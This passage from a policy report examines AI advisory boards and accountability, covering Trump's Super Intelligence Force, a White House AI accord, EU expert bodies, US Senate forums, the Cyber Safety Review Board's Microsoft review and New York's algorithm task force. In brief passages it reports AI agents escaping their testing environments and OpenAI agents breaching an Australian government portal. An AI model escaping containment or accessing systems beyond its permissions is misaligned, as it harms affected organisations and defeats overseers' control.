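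### A task force of officials

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (the Force) on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI of every kind. Four officials lead it:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and technology
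- Scott Kupor, director of the federal government's personnel office

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, as members of Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and has no budget or authority under any statute, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

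Keeping company executives off the Force removes one obvious conflict of interest, but industry is still part of the discussion. Kupor told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that he would first seek views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and that the Force would stay in close touch with AI companies. Curi also reports that the administration is divided: the Treasury secretary and the chief of staff have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that new rules could slow development or reduce competition. A body of officials can therefore contain much of the disagreement people expect from a mixed board, although nobody in this one has the job of speaking for the people AI might harm.

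Officials also have powers that advisers lack. Ferguson was coordinating with OpenAI and Anthropic while his agency was already investigating them over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. The companies therefore have more reason to answer his questions than they had to answer another member of the Homeland Security board.

Civil-rights groups have no seat on Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the Force is to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Civil-rights groups could count as public-interest groups, which is the closest Trump's announcement comes to giving them a role, but it gives such groups no right to see a draft or receive an answer.

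The way the Force divided its work does little to help them. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and responsibility, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Effects on workers went to the Department of Labor. Discrimination could still come up in Kupor's infrastructure committee or Ferguson's enforcement committee, but judging by their titles, it is not the main task of either.

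An earlier executive order on AI made a similar omission. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) found that the order did not mention civil rights, algorithmic discrimination or equity. The foundation accepted that better protection for hospitals, community banks and utilities would benefit Black communities along with everyone else, but it worried that the order treated AI policy entirely as a matter of security and innovation. The Force's committees have roughly the same focus.

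### Who will write the risk report?

At the October meeting, the Force commissioned a report on AI risk. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology will write it, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This is the council to which Trump named the 12 executives and investors. The report will cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

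The third area creates the clearest conflict of interest. If the council considered whether developers should have to prove they can shut down a model before releasing it, Zuckerberg's company might have to pay for the proof, as might the one Brin co-founded. Huang's company sells chips to developers and could lose orders if the requirement slowed them down. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. All four could give honest advice, but they would have a large financial stake in the outcome.

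The conflict is also uneven, because Meta, Google and Nvidia each have a leader or founder among the council's first members, while OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, do not. If the report favoured a control that Meta already used, the absent companies would have no member to object. Goldman noticed in March that the council did not include Sam Altman, Musk or anyone from Microsoft. At the time, their absence seemed mainly to reflect who was in favour at the White House, but it matters more now that the council is studying rules that could affect them.

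The White House named Sacks, a member of the Force, co-chair of the science council in March. Clayton said in October that Sacks would lead the risk study, so a member of the body that asked for the advice will also lead the work of giving it. Kupor has a connection too, since he was a managing partner at Andreessen's firm before he joined the government. Both connections make it harder to present the study as an outside check on the Force, though neither is evidence of a bad report.

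Federal ethics law may do little to limit members' financial conflicts of interest. Members of earlier science councils served as special government employees, and if current members do too, section 208 applies to them. But that section covers only a "particular matter", and a broad study of AI risk probably isn't one. A recommendation aimed at the few companies that build frontier models would come closer to qualifying.

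The council could reduce the problem fairly easily by giving the section on model control to members without AI holdings, appointing independent safety researchers to some of the empty seats, and publishing each member's financial interests beside the report. Research staff could write the first draft, as they often do. The Force's 120 days run out in mid-February 2027, which leaves little time to recruit anyone.

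### The accord and its December deadlines

Company leaders have a formal part in the administration's AI policy through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk signed the one-page document on 29 September, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. *Trump's AI task force starts work* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties, and at first it had no dates.

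The signatories agreed on dates when they met the Force on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, each company made these commitments:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
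- Also by 31 January, aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These are more specific than anything companies publicly promised when the Homeland Security board released its framework. Anyone can check in January whether Meta has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor is any good, because the accord sets no date for finishing an audit. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Most civil-rights groups would presumably support that safety aim, but it does not cover a hiring model that works as its maker expected and still rejects qualified Black applicants.

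Nobody from a civil-rights group signed the accord, and the published accounts of the December meeting mention only officials and the six companies. Comparing the accord with the Homeland Security board's work does not show that leaving out public-interest members made the commitments firmer, because the circumstances also differed. The companies were negotiating with officials who controlled investigations and government contracts, two months after an agreement with the president. The board had offered general guidance to sixteen sectors, days after an election that its chair's party had lost.

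### Europe's 52 experts

The European Commission appointed a broader group, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, in June 2018. Unlike the Homeland Security board, this group took applications. Its 52 members included academics and people from Google, IBM, Bosch, the online fashion retailer Zalando, a trade-union confederation, the European consumer organisation BEUC and Access Now. Industry was the largest bloc, and Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group.

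The group published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018, received several hundred comments, and released the final text on 8 April 2019. The final guidelines were voluntary and set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and a member of the group, attacked the result the same day in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. He called the process "ethics washing" and said that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. His best evidence came from the drafting. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at Zalando, had spent months preparing a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By Metzinger's account, Ala-Pietilä asked him to drop the word "non-negotiable", and then many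 industry members, along with others who wanted a positive vision, insisted on removing the phrase "red lines". The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

Metzinger's account is more informative than a count of seats because he took part in the negotiation and describes a specific change and who pushed for it. No member of the Homeland Security board has published anything comparable. His is still one person's account of a long negotiation. It also doesn't describe a simple fight between ethicists and industry, since his partner in drafting the red lines worked for a company and some of the people who wanted them removed did not work for one.

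Defenders replied that the guidelines were useful even without prohibitions. Luciano Floridi, another philosopher in the group, called them a clear benchmark for judging whether someone was developing AI responsibly. Metzinger disliked the compromise but still thought the guidelines were the best of their kind in the world. He wanted universities and civil society to take the debate back from industry.

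The group's later work is stronger evidence that its membership did not determine its positions. In June 2019, it published policy recommendations that called for a ban on the mass scoring of individuals with AI. Mostly the same members had declined to rule out the practice in the April guidelines. One possible reason for the change is that the guidelines were meant for companies and the recommendations for governments. A company may accept a legal ban on something it does not sell more readily than a list of prohibitions in an ethics code. Metzinger's public criticism may also have helped.

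The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans social scoring but does not cover military systems, including autonomous weapons. The European Parliament and the national governments made those decisions, and a voluntary text from an expert group could not have made them binding.

### A legal rule on balance

The same Act requires a permanent Advisory Forum, and article 67 sets out its membership in more detail than any rule that governed the Homeland Security board. The Forum must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, small and medium-sized companies and larger ones. The Commission must choose members from industry, start-ups, smaller companies, civil society and academia. It appoints them for two years and can extend their terms by up to four more.

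The article gives no numbers. Under a strict reading, companies would have 11 seats on an evenly split 22-seat board, and about half of those would go to smaller firms. Large companies would have five or six seats, compared with 13 on the Homeland Security board.

The Forum's five permanent members are the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, its cybersecurity agency, and the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The rights agency's permanent seat guarantees that the Forum includes a member that works on discrimination, whoever chooses the other members. But as a public body, the agency can't campaign against the Commission as a civil-rights group could. The standards bodies make the balance between commercial and non-commercial members harder to judge. They are not companies, but companies supply many of the people who write their standards, and ETSI has many corporate members.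 Counting all three as non-commercial could make the Forum look more balanced than it is.

The Forum advises the Commission and the board of national representatives that helps to apply the Act. The Commission must consult the Forum before requesting technical standards. This is a useful chance to be heard, because a company that follows the resulting standards can generally presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. The Commission does not have to take the Forum's advice. The Forum must meet at least twice a year, elect its own co-chairs and publish an annual report.

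Vergnolle's objection to industry members was strongest for a group that helps enforce the law against them. The Forum falls between enforcement and voluntary guidance, since its companies advise on standards that they will later have to meet. The balance rule limits how many votes the companies could cast, but it doesn't address the problem that Redert and Bursens found on the EU's financial councils, where consumer representatives had seats but lacked the staff to work through technical proposals.

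### The Senate's closed forums

The US Senate's AI forums of 2023 had a similar mix of members to the Homeland Security board, including some of the same people. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened nine forums between September and December with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The first brought Altman, Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Satya Nadella, Sundar Pichai and Bill Gates together with Maya Wiley, Rumman Chowdhury and the researcher Deborah Raji. It also included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, whereas the Homeland Security board had no labour representative.

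Schumer kept the press and public out, and senators could not question the guests aloud at that first session. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, objected that technology billionaires were lobbying senators behind closed doors. Josh Hawley, a Republican, compared the event to a cocktail party for big technology companies. Schumer argued that people would speak more frankly in private and that ordinary committees would also hold public hearings. When he asked the guests whether government should have a role in regulating AI, all of them raised a hand, but the question was too broad to commit them to any particular policy.

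The four senators published their roadmap in May 2024, asking Congress to work towards spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. They left most decisions about regulation to the committees. Civil-society groups responded with a "shadow report" that called for enforceable rules and gave more attention to discrimination, workers and the power of large companies. Evan Greer of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future said the roadmap read as if Altman and industry lobbyists had written it.

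In fairness to the senators, they had never presented the roadmap as a bill, and they did support a federal privacy law and ask committees to look for gaps in the laws that protect people from biased AI. Critics could reply that the roadmap gave a figure for funding but few figures in its sections on protection.

The $32 billion figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the body that EPIC had sued for its records. The commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, was also a guest at the first forum, and another member, Catz of Oracle, now sits on the science council. An industry-heavy body had supplied the roadmap's most concrete proposal two years before Wiley or Shuler joined the discussions. Inviting them could not undo that head start, particularly as the guests had no part in writing the final text.

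### Reading across the cases

These cases show no clear trend between a body's share of company members and how people received it. The science council had the most executives and drew complaints about missing scientists. The Senate forums included prominent civil-rights and labour leaders, but critics still said the result favoured industry. Europe's expert group had a large industry bloc, yet even its best-known critic considered its guidelines better than the alternatives.

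These bodies differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of membership. Trump's council advises a president who wants faster development, while the Commission appointed its experts when it was already considering regulation. The Senate guests only spoke, whereas the European experts wrote their own text. Critics in 2026 were also reacting to far more capable AI than critics in 2019 were. "Reception" here mostly means what politicians, campaigners and journalists said, not the public ratings in the survey experiments.

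Comparisons within a single body are safer, because more stays the same. The European group avoided a prohibition in one document and recommended it in the next, with nearly identical members. Civil-rights leaders took part in the Senate forums, and allies of theirs rejected the product. Neither case shows what would have happened with different members. To learn that, a researcher would need something like two successive terms of the Advisory Forum, with the same mandate and rules but a different balance of seats, and access to the drafts from both.

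## Do these boards make companies and governments more accountable?

A body can win praise without making anyone answer to it, so accountability needs a test of its own. For an advisory board, Bovens's definition comes down to four questions that an outsider can check:

1. Can the board demand information?
2. Can it question the company or agency in public?
3. Does the company or agency have to reply?
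4. Can the board trigger a consequence, even an informal one such as damaging publicity?

The table applies these questions to the Homeland Security board, Meta's advisory group and two other bodies. The Cyber Safety Review Board investigated major hacks for the US government from 2022 to 2025. New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force spent 2018 and 2019 studying the software that city agencies use to make decisions about residents.

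| Body | Demand information? | Question in public? | Require a reply? | Trigger a consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security board | No | No, it met in private | No | No |
| Meta's advisory group | No | Only through members' open letters | No | Two members left, but Meta kept its new rules |
| Review Board | No, it relied on cooperation | It took evidence in private, then published its findings | No, but Microsoft gave one | Yes, through publicity and Congress |
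| New York task force | No | It held public forums | No | No |

On paper, the Review Board had hardly more power than the others. It still got a good deal further.

### The Review Board and Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user's identity. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021, but never did. The State Department spotted the intrusion before Microsoft, using detailed logs available only to customers who paid for a premium service.

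The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) called the hack preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Board members also interviewed other large cloud providers and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked.

The clearest case of accountability was Microsoft's correction of a blog post. In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. It told the Review Board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but left the post uncorrected. Members kept asking about it, and Microsoft updated the post on 12 March 2024, as the review was ending. Until then, customers could have believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw, when it still did not know how the hackers had got the key. The Review Board had no legal power over the post and had not yet published its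 findings.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, accepted responsibility for every issue in the review. Smith (2024) told Congress in *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* that 16 of the 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft and that the company was acting on all of them. He also said that part of senior executives' pay would depend on progress with security.

The Review Board does not deserve credit for all of these changes. Smith says Microsoft started its main security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023 and expanded it in January 2024 after a separate Russian attack. Both dates are before the review came out, although TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* describes the programme as a response to it. The review is more likely to have prompted the pay rule, because Microsoft announced the rule the month after the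 review came out, and the Review Board had recommended holding senior officers accountable.

According to Microsoft's own figures in *Securing our future* (2026), sign-in methods that resist phishing protected 99.97 percent of the company's user and device pairs by July 2026. Smith had invited federal officials to receive a detailed briefing on the Review Board's behalf, but the Review Board has had no members to follow up since January 2025.

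### How it handled conflicts of interest

Eight federal officials and four members from outside government took part in the Microsoft review. The outside members included people from a bank and Verizon but no civil-rights leader, so this was not a mixed board.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, appointed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Those from outside government served as special government employees and disclosed their finances. CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) explains that the department kept four members out of the Microsoft review. One was the deputy chair, Heather Adkins of Google, which competes with Microsoft. Her replacement, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, one of the 20 organisations that gave information to the review. The department's ethics lawyers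 had cleared all 12 participants.

Representative Andrew Garbarino, a Republican, thought these rules fell short. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board’s Efficacy* (2025), he complained that neither Congress nor the public could see how officials chose members or decided who should step aside. He also thought a company might refuse to share information with a body that included its competitors, though Microsoft did cooperate. His complaint about transparency is fair, but publishing each recusal with its reason would largely fix the problem.

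### Did the task matter more than the membership?

In April 2024, Homeland Security published the Review Board's report faulting Microsoft. That same month, Mayorkas appointed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to the department's AI board. Neither board could compel anyone to act, and both included people from industry. But the Review Board had to establish what had gone wrong at a particular company, while the AI board had to write general guidance for sixteen sectors, so its members did not have to explain past conduct.

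The Review Board's earlier work supports the same conclusion. Its first review covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and its second covered the hacking gang Lapsus$. The Board had the same legal powers in all three reviews, but only the third centred on one company's decisions, and only that one ended with a company president apologising to Congress.

The Review Board's task probably mattered more than its membership, although the membership made its findings believable. Few people would have trusted the review if Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had helped to write it. The board's senior officials, from agencies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency, may also have given companies a reason to cooperate that a panel of campaigners could not have given them.

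A mixed board could do the same kind of task. Suppose a utility's AI system wrongly disconnects 400 homes, most of them in one neighbourhood. The board would investigate, and executives from the utility and its software supplier would answer questions but not vote. An engineer might trace the fault to bad sensor data, while a civil-rights member might ask who lived in those homes and whether they had complained before. The Review Board's record can't show how much a civil-rights member would add, because that board never had one.

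### The limits of voluntary cooperation

The Review Board's greatest weakness was that it could not compel evidence, though Microsoft's cooperation hid this. The Biden administration wanted Congress to give the board a limited power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to provide information, with only the federal members voting on their use. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have given the board a basis in law, but Congress did not pass it. Garbarino opposed subpoena power while the questions about conflicts of interest remained open.

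Robert Silvers, who chaired the Review Board, described an alternative way to put pressure on companies in *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024). CISA would assess cloud providers every year against the recommended practices and name any company that withheld information. This pressure works best on companies whose customers read such reports, and a cloud provider's customers are more likely to do so than those of a small firm selling hiring software.

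The Review Board could not choose its own cases either. Biden had wanted it to begin with SolarWinds, which had prompted him to create it, but it started with Log4j. Garbarino blamed the Review Board for ignoring the president, whereas CISA said the White House and the department had made the decision. If CISA is right, officials could keep the Review Board from examining incidents that might embarrass them, which made it a weaker check on government than on companies.

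On 20 January 2025, Acting Secretary Huffman dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board and the AI board in the same memo. The cyber board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of China-linked hackers who had broken into nine US telecommunications companies. Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive that new administrations replace advisers fairly routinely, but that any harm to the investigation was unfortunate. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reported that the seats were still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft's email service failed for most of a day and the company wrote its own account of the failure.

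### New York City's task force

The bill that created the New York task force was originally much stronger and would have made city agencies publish the source code of their automated decision systems. The city administration objected that this would violate contracts with vendors (Greyerbiehl, 2019, *Automated Decision System Task Force*). The City Council replaced the requirement with a task force and passed the bill in December 2017.

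The task force brought together city officials, academics and advocates, but had no right to the information it needed. According to InfoQ (2018), the mayor's office had kept mandatory reporting out of the law, arguing that it would reveal companies' proprietary information. The law professor Frank Pasquale answered that the city had more leverage than its vendors. A city that buys software can make disclosure a condition of the contract.

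In April 2019, more than a year after the law took effect, city officials told a council hearing that they had not settled on a definition of an automated decision system. They also could not name one for the task force to study in detail. Two task force members acted as critics of sorts at that stage, giving the council joint evidence on how the law was working (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*).

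The final report came out in November 2019, and the mayor created the post of algorithms officer. One member called the task force a waste, in *NYC’s algorithm task force was ‘a waste,’ member says* (2019). Julia Stoyanovich was milder and said in the city's press release that such systems were difficult to manage and oversee. Greyerbiehl, writing for a group that campaigns against surveillance, thought the report offered only broad ideas that the city could have had without a task force.

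In MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, a city spokesperson defended the task force's work. She said that members had reviewed examples from policing, education, transport and emergency management, and had reached "overwhelming consensus" on the main recommendations. The members may well have seen those examples after the April hearing. But consensus is easier to reach on broad recommendations, and reviewing examples that officials chose is different from being able to ask for any system in use.

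Human Rights Watch (2019) noted that the city's new oversight function did not cover the police's investigative tools, including Patternizr, which the police department had designed to find patterns of crime. A civil-rights member would probably have wanted oversight to start with these tools.

### Do boards work indirectly?

Supporters of advisory boards can accept most of this and argue that the benefits come later and outside the board itself. A board may set norms that companies adopt, teach its members things they use in other work, or create a record that legislators and courts rely on.

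The evidence is strongest that boards help by putting facts on the record. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Microsoft President Testifies on Past Security Failures, Accountability Measures* (2024) describes how the committee questioned Smith in public two months after the Microsoft review came out, drawing on facts the Review Board had supplied. The board's Lapsus$ review also had a traceable effect on a regulator. In November 2023, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules against SIM swapping, a fraud in which a criminal takes over someone's phone number. The commission's chair said that it was adopting a recommendation from the Review Board. This is stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts, because an official with the power to act named the source.

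New York is a weaker example. A later law requires the city to publish a yearly list of algorithmic tools that affect residents' rights, benefits or safety. *The algorithmic city* (2026) presents this as putting the task force's arguments into law. That may be right, but advocates had been demanding disclosure since before the task force began, and a councillor proposed an annual list soon after it finished. The advocates also wrote their own account of the process, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), which documented what had gone wrong and identified systems that agencies were using. The task force gave the advocates something to respond to, but they did much of the record-keeping themselves.

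Changes in norms are harder to credit to a board. Microsoft mapped the Review Board's recommendations onto its own engineering plans, which is some evidence of the board's influence. The public record of the launch of the Homeland Security board's framework includes no comparable company plan.

Members do learn from serving on boards, as Axon's advisers said when they resigned, but confidentiality rules can stop them from sharing what they learn. The Review Board's private-sector members could not share what they learned with their employers. This protected the companies under review, but a similar rule on a mixed board would stop civil-rights leaders from warning the groups they represent.

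A lawsuit based on a board's findings would be the most direct use of its record, but none of these four bodies offers a clear example. Investigators may also have to limit the use of their findings in lawsuits to get cooperation. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's bill to create an investigative body that could not assign legal fault or liability. Companies might talk more freely to such a body, but people harmed by a system would have to prove fault themselves.

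### Do boards delay or replace binding rules?

New York is the best evidence for the opposite view. Councillors replaced a binding duty in a bill with a task force, whose report came nearly two years after the vote. Rashida Richardson, who edited the advocates' account, said in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019) that the new algorithms officer was only the mayor's attempt to look as if he had done something.

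Even without the task force, New Yorkers might not have got the source-code rule. The administration opposed it, and the council might have passed nothing. The rule might also have achieved less than its supporters hoped, because source code alone often does not reveal what data a system learned from or how an agency uses its results. The fairest comparison is between the task force and a modest binding duty, such as the yearly list that the city later adopted. The council could have required both in 2017.

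The evidence from Homeland Security is mostly about intentions. Mayorkas hoped the voluntary framework would ward off hasty regulation, which suggests he saw the two as alternatives to some extent. But Trump's revocation of Biden's order is enough to explain why work on mandatory guidelines stopped. The Review Board's record suggests that a board's advice can instead lead to regulation, since its Lapsus$ recommendation helped produce a binding rule within months.

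It is a warning sign when lawmakers remove a duty as they create a board, which happened in New York but not with the other three bodies. A deadline for the board's report would also help, as long as a binding default took effect if the deadline passed without agreement.

### Do governments respond to what they are told?

Both arguments depend on whether officials act on advice. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines this for public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia. It looks at who responded, how hard each government tried to reach people, and what officials did with the comments, then places each country on a scale from informing the public to letting it decide.

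| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models with openly available weights | A national AI roadmap | Safe and responsible AI |
| Time to comment | About five weeks | About one week | About nine weeks |
| Comments | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| What officials published | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it | A final roadmap six days after comments closed | A response that linked concerns to planned measures |

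All three governments informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments. Aaronson and Moreno rated none of the governments as responsive, because none had really changed its policy.

The American consultation let open-source developers comment when they had no seat on the Homeland Security board, but it now looks like a poorer substitute for a seat. On 21 March 2024, six days before the comment period ended, the official in charge said in a speech that his agency had listened to people's concerns, without saying what they were. Colombia's science ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments on its draft roadmap and used them in the final text. However, the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes.

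The rating seems a little harsh on Australia. Its government explained what it had heard and set up a temporary expert group, which operated until September 2024, to design the AI safeguards people had asked for. That is some response, even though the group was another advisory body.

The study shows how easily officials can thank people for advice without revealing whether they used it. Aaronson and Moreno also cite an OECD survey in which only 32 percent of people thought their government was likely to adopt opinions given in a public consultation. But three consultations are too few to show how governments behave in general, and no government could adopt every comment, because comments conflict. A board of 22 well-known people may also be harder to ignore than 326 written comments.

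### Which remedy fits which failure?

**A duty to reply** would address the problem of officials or companies ignoring advice by requiring the convener to accept or reject each recommendation by a set date and give reasons. The EU's financial supervisors already have to report how they used their advisers' work. Replies can be evasive, as when Meta told its Oversight Board that it was assessing whether a recommendation was feasible. The rule should therefore require a second answer some months later. This is probably the cheapest remedy, and it would have exposed the gap in the American and Colombian consultations.

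Published dissents can keep a board's report from implying that members agreed when they didn't. New York's spokesperson acknowledged that members had not agreed on everything, and some members took their complaints to journalists. A dissent in the official report would have reached the councillors along with the recommendations. It would also let a civil-rights leader endorse most of a report without appearing to endorse all of it. Members might stop compromising because they can always write separately, so a board could limit dissents to a page or two.

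Paid staff help members who have a seat but can't take full part in the board's work. The Review Board's members were volunteers, as SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* notes, but government staff supported them. On a mixed board, staff for the smaller nonprofits should report to them, because staff who report to the convener may be reluctant to draft criticism of it.

**The power to obtain documents** addresses the lack of information that crippled the New York task force. If a board studies government, the law can order agencies to hand over a list of their systems and the contracts behind them. Getting information from private companies is harder. Markey's proposed body could subpoena witnesses about hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, and it would employ engineers and forensic experts.

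A recent case shows why he thinks voluntary disclosure is too slow. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had, in June, breached a statistics portal used by an Australian government agency. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, and Australia's prime minister said it told his government on 10 September, through a general email inbox. Under the White House accord, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors, who may find such problems sooner, but the companies will choose the auditors.

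Subpoena power makes conflicts of interest more serious, since an executive could use it to see a competitor's secrets. The Biden administration's proposal to let only federal members vote on subpoenas would have dealt with part of this problem. Recused members should not see the documents either. Markey's bill also leaves a gap that would matter to civil-rights groups, because a system that discriminates against tenants but doesn't break into anything would fall outside the bill's main subject.

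**Protection from dismissal** addresses what happened in January 2025, when Huffman emptied the department's committees. That same week, the White House asked the three Democrats on a separate privacy and civil-liberties board to resign, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Markey would give his body five members, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. A fixed term protects members only if the law also limits the reasons for removal and the courts uphold that limit.

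Where the board sits in government also matters. A bipartisan House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would place a new investigations board inside CISA, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). A former DHS adviser argues in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that such a board should be independent of the department, because it may need to criticise how the department regulates infrastructure. Both bills were in committee in November and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

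Protecting members of a purely advisory board from any dismissal would be a mistake, because an elected government should be able to change its advisers. A narrower rule could let a new administration replace members but require the old ones to finish any open investigation or give their evidence to Congress. Huffman could still have dismissed the Review Board under that rule, but its work on Salt Typhoon would have reached people who could use it.
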